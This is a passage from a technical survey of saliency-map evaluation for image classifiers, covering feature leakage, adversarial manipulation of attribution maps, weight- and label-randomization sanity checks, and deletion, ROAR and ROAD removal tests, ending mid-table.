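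### Gradients on an uninformative part of the image

Because real photographs rarely come with a record of which pixels a network used, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines.

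Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of both a simple fully connected network and a ResNet-18 still highlighted the null block as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradients also mark places where the digit appears in other images. To check this, they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients highlighted only the digit.

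A simpler case shows why leakage occurs. Suppose an input has five positions, one of which holds +1 or −1 to indicate the class, while the others hold 0. A model can classify every input correctly by adding the five numbers, and its gradient is 1 at every position, including the four that hold 0. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same problem. Its gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could have appeared, and zero at positions where it never appears.

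These gradients correctly measure sensitivity, since a 1 in an empty position would change the output. They mislead only a user who reads them as showing what mattered in this particular input. In the five-number example, multiplying the gradient by the input solves the problem because the empty positions hold zeros. This fix does not carry over to BlockMNIST, where the null block is not empty, and attributions from IG, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked into that block.

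After adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to increase its error, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues saw a similar contrast on photographs when they retrained networks on only part of each image. For ordinary ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest when they kept less than about 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful.

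Later work has confirmed the leakage but found problems with adversarial training as a remedy. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found leakage with IG in a BlockMNIST network with 99.17% accuracy, and *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) concluded that adversarial robustness alone is not enough to prevent it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared training methods on three image datasets. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels, but the maps changed more relative to changes in the logits. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 96.3% to 70.8%. Blurring the internal activations during training made the maps more stable, but still less stable by this measure than those of ordinary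 networks. Adversarial training also produces a different model, so it cannot help explain an existing one.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter its map as much as possible. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of how much the map has changed, such as how far its centre has moved.
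2. Calculate how each pixel affects that measure, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it.
3. Keep every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.
4. After 300 rounds, choose the version with the greatest change in the map among those that still get the original label.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small classifier. After random changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. Changes designed to alter the attributions had a much larger effect. In one picture of a truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud without changing the predicted label. IG was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

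Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps are correct, because each gives the network's sensitivities at its own input. The fragility comes from the network, whose gradient changes by approximately Hδ for a small change δ to the input, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Changing thousands of pixels at once can make Hδ large even if no single pixel changes visibly.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. Starting from an image x, they adjusted a copy x′ to minimise

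‖A(x′) − T‖² + γ‖S(x′) − S(x)‖²

where A is the map, T is the target, S stands for all the network's outputs and γ sets how strictly those outputs must stay the same. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and produced another map that spelled out a sentence announcing the manipulation. In 100 trials for each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, the predicted class never changed.

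They attribute this to curvature. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. A short move along the surface can change the gradient's direction a lot only if the surface bends sharply. In the example at the start of this section, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.00016 changes its derivative from 1 to about 0, while the output changes by only 0.0001.

Their defence is to replace each ReLU, only when calculating the map, with a smooth curve called softplus:

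softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus is almost the same function as ReLU when β is large, and lowering β rounds off the bend. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most β · C · d, where C depends on the weights and d is the distance moved along the surface. Lowering β to around 1 recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a single-layer network and a particular type of noise. Softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

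An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, although this is much harder. The smoothed map also describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Stability does not prove faithfulness, because a method that gives every image the same map is perfectly stable, as Shah and colleagues note.

### Tests on newer networks

Researchers have repeated the manipulation results more often than the other results, though mostly on older or fairly small networks. *eXIAA* (2025) attacked gradient maps, IG and a version of DeepLIFT on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. The model's confidence in its original answer changed by less than 5% on average, except in the strongest attacks.

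Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a 2021 family of models that match images with text. On ImageNet, the regions highlighted before and after the attack overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical regions, while no probability changed by more than 0.004. The heatmaps showed how similar each image patch was to the text, rather than gradients, so the problem is not limited to gradient-based methods.

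The main evidence for shattered gradients and the density account still comes from the original experiments. The logit-shift result does not need to be replicated, because it follows from the softmax formula and holds for any network that uses softmax.

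## Checking that the scores depend on the trained model

A stable, sharp map is useless as an explanation of a network if the method would produce the same map for any network. Edge detectors mark sudden changes in brightness without using a network or training data, yet their output can look like an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge maps with saliency maps for Inception-v3, and some pairs looked strikingly similar. A viewer who expects the classifier to use the object can easily take the object's outline as confirmation.

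The resemblance does not prove that a method ignores the network, because a classifier may rely on edges. Adebayo and colleagues therefore kept the image fixed and changed the network.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Their first test removes what the network has learned:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
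3. Randomize one more layer at a time, moving from the output towards the input, until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A variant randomizes a single layer and leaves the others as they were, which shows whether the map depends on that layer.

The second test removes the connection between images and labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images.
2. Train a network with the same architecture until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. It has to memorize them, and does no better than chance on new images.
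3. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

If a model trained on shuffled diagnoses gives the same attribution map for a CT scan as a model trained on the real ones, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps with four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variation and covariation of small windows in the two maps. The fourth correlates the directions of their edges. Identical maps score 1 on each measure. Comparing gradient maps of 50 images with random noise gave averages within 0.002 of 0 on all four.

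### Why signed and unsigned correlations disagree

The two rank correlations can lead to opposite conclusions about methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and every gradient is either +1 or −1. The absolute scores are 8, 4, 2 and 1 whatever the signs of the gradients, so the unsigned correlation between any two maps is 1.

If the signs are kept, scores of 8, −4, 2 and −1 might become 8, 4, −2 and −1 after randomization, for a rank correlation of 0.2. The average correlation over all 16 combinations of signs is 0, because reversing every sign reverses the order of the pixels and so flips the sign of the correlation. The unsigned measure therefore reflects the picture, which has not changed, while the signed measure reflects the network's contribution.

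### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Two of the methods in the experiment are new here. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes backwards through a ReLU. The ordinary gradient becomes zero where the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also replaces negative signals with zero:

R_in = R_out if z > 0 and R_out > 0, and otherwise R_in = 0

Here z is the unit's input, R_out is the signal arriving from the layer above, and R_in is the signal passed down. At (1, 1), the gradients of S = 3·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) are 3 and −2, but guided backpropagation gives 3 and 0. It drops the evidence against the class, and its maps of real images look much cleaner.

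Grad-CAM works with the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on of the last convolutional layer:

M = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ · Aₖ)

The weight aₖ is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to feature map k, averaged over all positions. If A₁ = (4, 0) and A₂ = (0, 2), with weights 0.5 and −1, the result is (2, 0). Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse because the last layer has few positions. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

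### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Their maps changed substantially when the weights became random, and again when the labels did.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this check. Adebayo and colleagues reported that neither method's maps changed, however many layers of the network they randomized. When they trained a network on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Guided backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and one with random weights.

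These results somewhat overstate the failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept both methods' maps unchanged when early layers were randomized. With their own code, randomizing the last layer still had no effect on the guided backpropagation map.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception-v3, the IG and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape. The maps' unsigned correlation with the originals also stayed high, but their signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An analyst who looked only at brightness could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

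Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, had already objected to an earlier version of the claim. They argued that the scores appeared insensitive because the comparison ignored signs and, for IG, counted pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. In a handwritten digit with a black baseline, most pixels are black and score zero for every network, so the unsigned correlation is high whatever the weights are. The objection is correct, and IG passes if the comparison uses signed scores. But the warning still applies to most published heatmaps, because they show only absolute values.

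Even a plain gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A smaller example is a row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, with the output S = Σᵢ ReLU(3xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁), where the weights 3 and −1 are arbitrary. Away from the ends of the row, the gradients are 0 for the dark pixels, 2 for the bright ones and 3 for the bright pixel at the edge. The edge stands out because some units there are on and others are off, while units in a uniform area are all in the same state.

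### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the failure of guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that, in a convolutional network with one hidden layer of many random filters, the method approximately reproduces the input image for any class.

The reason is that a filter is active only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch of image it covers. Suppose a patch is (1, 0) and four filters are active, two with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1). In each pair, one filter receives a signal of +1 from above and the other −1. The gradient is the sum of the weights multiplied by these signals:

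(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. With random signals, the gradient does not cancel exactly and leaves noise.

When the filters are small, this works with a realistic number of them. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected network does not process the image in small patches, and even with 70,000 hidden units its maps were worse than those of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

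Training changes which image patches appear in the guided backpropagation map. In a trained VGG-16, the early filters respond mostly to edges and later ones remove much of the background, which leaves a clean outline of the object. But Nie and colleagues found that the map was almost the same whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, the gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

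So the method's scores depend on the trained convolutional layers, but hardly on the layers that turn their features into a decision. The scores can suggest which parts of the image the network still represents, but they cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### How layers of positive numbers erase the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including a popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This version, the z⁺ rule, divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. The share of unit i's score that goes to input j is

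[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺

where h is an input's activation, w its weight, and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Passing scores back through a layer therefore means multiplying them by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

Cv = c(γᵀv)

The number γᵀv only scales the vector c, so every class ends up with the same pattern.

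Suppose each layer keeps two thirds of a score in place and moves one third to the other position. One class starts with the scores (1, 0) and another with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Scores for the first class | Scores for the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.556 and 0.444 | 0.444 and 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.502 and 0.498 | 0.498 and 0.502 |

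On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in a picture of both animals were almost identical. Across 200 images, the SSIM between the maps for the correct class and a random class was close to 1 for the affected methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. This comparison is a useful check on its own because it needs no random weights and only one extra map per image.

The version of LRP that matches gradient times input on ReLU networks does not have the problem. Neither does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores affect each other, but its maps converged too when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction. Their theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear.

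*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both failures. It shows that guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule both remove terms that point away from a layer's activations. The result resembles the activations, and this resemblance carries down to the image. This also happens with random weights, as long as they point evenly in all directions.

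Their account predicts that other changes to the top layers should alter the maps, whereas the rank-one account predicts that no change should. When they set most of the top weights in VGG-16 to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their resemblance to the image. A method can therefore fail the standard test and still respond to other changes in the same layers.

### When the map should stay similar

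A map can also stay the same because the trained and random networks use the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network therefore responds to the digit, and a trained network should too.

They designed tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced different-looking maps for a random network.

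Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, but the maps show that guided backpropagation can reflect training. They are also compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation, because each network's convolutional layers could learn to filter out the irrelevant object. Yona and Greenfeld did not compare maps for different classes within one network, the comparison on which guided backpropagation does worst.

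*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives further reasons to expect similar maps before and after randomizing the later layers. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no change to the later layers can make the output depend on it. A faithful map therefore gives that patch a score near zero in both cases.

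Large activations also tend to remain influential when weights are randomized. Suppose a unit with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Zheng and colleagues doubt that this explains the failures described above, because when they started the backward pass in VGG-16's upper layers from only the weakest tenth of the active units, they got nearly the same maps as from the strongest tenth.

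Skip connections are a clearer case. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34. The logits before and after were strongly correlated because most of the signal had bypassed the layer. The LRP map also barely changed, which accurately reflected the layer's small contribution.

Failing the randomization test is evidence against a method only if the model's output changed in a way that the map should have reflected, so the test should compare the logits as well as the maps. If the logits before and after randomization are unrelated but the signed scores are nearly identical, the map cannot explain what the randomized layers do and is unsuitable for finding faults in them.

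### Why noise gets a perfect score

Passing is much weaker evidence, because a map can change for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network computes. SSIM, for example, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0, which is the best possible result. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

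A useless method can therefore pass the test. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and output the noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, but none of the maps would contain any information about the image. The gradients of deep networks somewhat resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods on this test.

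A method can also pass a randomization test by producing blank maps. In *Playing the network backward*, the output of a fully random ResNet-50 no longer depended on which parts of the image were present, so LIME and a version of SHAP produced constant maps. These maps received a similarity of 0 by convention.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether randomization has an effect, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradients and IG in tests that blurred the highest-scoring patches, but worse under randomization. Sarpong and Commey also treat randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient.

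### Revised tests and results for transformers

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct these faults. They recommend keeping the signs of the scores and dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score instead of stretching it to a fixed range, because stretching lets one extreme pixel affect all the others. They also recommend randomizing the layers from the input upwards, or all at once, so that no trained early layers remain to shape the result.

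Their Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained and random networks. On ImageNet, the SSIM of gradient-based methods rose sharply, so they looked less sensitive to the weights. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule hardly changed. The largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. This kind of noise therefore seems to explain a small part of the difference.

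Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates the entropy ξ = −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin. The result is the relative increase after full randomization:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If 90% of a trained network's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's scores spread evenly over ten bins, the entropy is 2.30, and the result is about 6. A higher result is better, assuming that a random network should produce a less orderly map. No method ranked first in all four combinations of network and dataset, and none reached the entropy of purely random scores.

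This measure also has a weakness, because entropy ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved the whole highlighted area from a dog to a cloud without changing the values, the result would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map.

How the random weights are drawn can also matter. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with normal and uniform distributions, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depended on the randomization technique. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation and similar methods reproduced the image much less accurately when each weight came from a uniform distribution.

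Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to HiT, a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps, and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomization. This is evidence that HiT's maps depend on its trained weights, but it does not show how gradient-based scores behave in other transformers. Standard transformers have skip connections around every block, so randomizing a single block may leave much of the output intact, as it did in ResNet-34.

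## Checking scores by removing features and by planting known ones

A method can pass a randomization test even if its maps highlight the wrong features. Removal tests check whether the highlighted features affect the output. If the highest-scoring pixels matter most, blanking them out should change the output more than blanking out any others.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test has four steps:

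1. Rank the features by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the first few with a filling value, such as black or the average colour, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original input remains.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. The output should then rise early, which gives a larger area. Some researchers combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

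Suppose a picture has four patches, each with a value of 1 when visible and 0 when blanked out, and the output is

S = 0.7·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄

The first two patches could be a dog's eyes, either of which is enough for the network. Two rankings of the patches give these outputs:

| Share removed or restored | Deletion, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Deletion, order 1, 3, 4, 2 | Insertion, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Insertion, order 1, 3, 4, 2 |
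|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.475 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.775 |

The area is the sum of half the first value, half the last value and all the values in between, divided by 4. For the first deletion curve, this is (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.475.

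The first ranking scores better on deletion because it removes both eyes early, while the second scores better on insertion because the other eye adds nothing once one is visible. The tests disagree, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency did on the short review, even though the model is simple and gives sensible outputs for every altered picture.

If both tests use the same filling value, the insertion curve read from right to left shows the effect of removing the least important features first. Some papers therefore describe the two tests as removing either the most or the least relevant features first.

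### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar picture

A deletion curve may fall because the greyed-out picture is unlike the training data, and not because the evidence for the answer is gone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered pictures are unfamiliar to it. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test pictures correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, so unfamiliarity accounted for about five sixths of the original network's drop in accuracy.

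A steep deletion curve is hard to interpret when the network isn't retrained after pixels are removed. When Hooker and colleagues tested removal without retraining, accuracy fell fast after they removed the pixels that gradients, IG and guided backpropagation ranked highest, but it also fell fast after they removed pixels at random. Most of the evidence for the improved versions of IG, such as Left IG and Integrated Decision Gradients, comes from tests of this kind.

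### ROAR: removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues' solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

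The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so they are no longer unfamiliar input. If its accuracy is still high, the removed pixels held little information that the remaining pixels don't also provide. Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest should therefore make accuracy fall sharply.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR (remove and retrain) to 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), which required 540 altered datasets. It also tested two rankings that ignore the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

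Gradients, IG and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They were no better than the edge detector. At 90% removal, the three were within about five percentage points of each other. Averaging 15 maps with SmoothGrad did worse than using a single map, for both gradients and IG.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. They are closely related because the average square equals the variance plus the square of the average. Both tended to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed scattered pixels.

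The basic methods may have done poorly partly because of how the signs of the scores were handled. Squaring the scores without any averaging moved all three methods slightly above the random ranking. Squaring cannot change a ranking by absolute value, so the original rankings presumably put pixels with strongly negative scores last, even though those pixels can strongly affect the output.

### A retrained network is a different network

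The main objection to ROAR is that it explains one network and tests another. Suppose a dataset has three features,

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n − z, x₃ = n

where z determines the class and n is random noise. A network that computes x₁ − x₃ recovers z exactly, so it depends heavily on x₃. If an attribution method correctly says so, ROAR removes x₃ and trains a new network, which can compute (x₁ − x₂)/2 instead. Accuracy stays the same, and the correct attribution looks worthless.

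Hooker and colleagues reply that if the new network is less accurate without the removed pixels, those pixels were very probably informative for the original network too. They acknowledge that accuracy may not fall if the remaining pixels contain the same information. They therefore test several levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of that information is removed.

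This answer is sound when accuracy falls, but much weaker when accuracy holds up. A sharp fall at 90% removal shows that the data are redundant, but not which copy of the information the original network used. ROAR therefore measures how well a ranking identifies the information in a dataset, and only indirectly how a particular network uses it.

The same ambiguity affects their demonstration on artificial data. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that retraining is necessary. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use uninformative features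 to cancel it, as x₃ does in the smaller example. The fall without retraining may therefore show that the original model really did depend on the uninformative features.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation, and it only compares methods. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that ROAR cannot show whether the map for a particular image is faithful.

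### What the shape of the removed area gives away

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the position of the grey pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test covers the object with grey. The new network can then classify the picture by which side is grey. Its accuracy remains perfect, so the good map gets the worst possible result.

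They describe the effect with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels the test removed) and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information in the mask that the altered image doesn't already provide.

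In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class and the mask contains one bit. The grey area reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and the total is one bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hid the mask, the third term would be one bit and cancel the second.

The effect is large on real pictures. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, with no pixel values, for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from IG averaged over noisy copies, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. This is one explanation for how a method can do worse than random under ROAR, since a mask that traces the object can reveal its class and a random mask can't.

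The Remove and Debias (ROAD) test fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12, so the eight weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the filled pixel gets 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It also adds a little random noise, which keeps a network from detecting the averages.

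To see whether this made the test more consistent, they ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and calculated the rank correlations between the results.

| Rankings compared | Filled with a fixed colour | Filled with neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
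| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the noise-averaged version of IG ranked last among four IG variants if the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked top if removal started with the least important. With the new filling, it ranked top in both tests. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Evaluating IG took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

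ROAD improves on a plain deletion test with little extra computation, but a correlation of about 0.6 still allows substantial disagreement. All eight methods were variants of IG or guided backpropagation, so the figures may not apply to a wider range of methods.

ROAR and ROAD also seem to favour blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), ROAR on CIFAR-10 showed no fall in accuracy for IG or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. To test whether smoothness was the reason, the researchers blurred the maps from their own method, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM, even though blurring adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in both tests.

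### How well the tests agree with one another

If a removal test measures faithfulness, it should rank attribution methods in a similar order across images, and different tests should agree. Tomsett and colleagues checked this with techniques that psychologists use to assess questionnaires. They trained a network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and compared plain gradients, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with an edge detector as a control.

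One of their measures is the average fall in the output over L removal steps:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] · Σₖ (S₀ − Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the output after k steps and the result is averaged over all images. In the four-patch example, removing the patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the AOPC is 2.6/5 = 0.52. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 gives 0.30. A high value is good when the most important features go first, and a low value is good when the least important go first. A second measure removes single pixels and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting change in the output.

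To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings from different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give a value of 1, and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 when the edge detector, which was unusually easy to rank, was left out. Filling pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered the 0.37 to 0.13.

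An average over 10,000 images can be very precise and still be a poor guide to which method will give the best map for the next image. The top method also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked first with average-colour filling, and SHAP ranked first with random filling.

Removing the least important pixels first almost reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, even though the edge detector does not use the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge map gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour loses little information.

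The network's confidence also contributed. The network gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99. For these images, the output is already saturated, so removing pixels with negative scores can hardly raise it, and gradient times input and SHAP did worse than random. Both methods did better than random on the 1,600 images with probabilities of 0.8 or less.

Across images, SHAP's AOPC values for the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77, even though one value should be high and the other low. The positive correlation suggests that some images lose their label easily whichever pixels are removed first, so the measures partly reflect how fragile each image is.

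The study covered one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that removal tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. It still matters in practice because, as Sarpong and Commey note, studies on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

### Gradients against perturbations in 2026

*Playing the network backward* contains one of the more careful recent comparisons. It uses 565 ImageNet test images and three networks, with settings chosen on separate images. It ranks pixels by absolute score and tracks the logit, which avoids the flattening caused by softmax. One test removes small groups of pixels and averages the logit over roughly the first fifth of the removals. The other removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels, in order of their total score, until the whole image is gone. Lower values are better in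 both tests, but only values in the same column are comparable.

| Method | ViT-B/16, pixels | ViT-B/16, squares | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, squares | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 | 10.96 | 6.47 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
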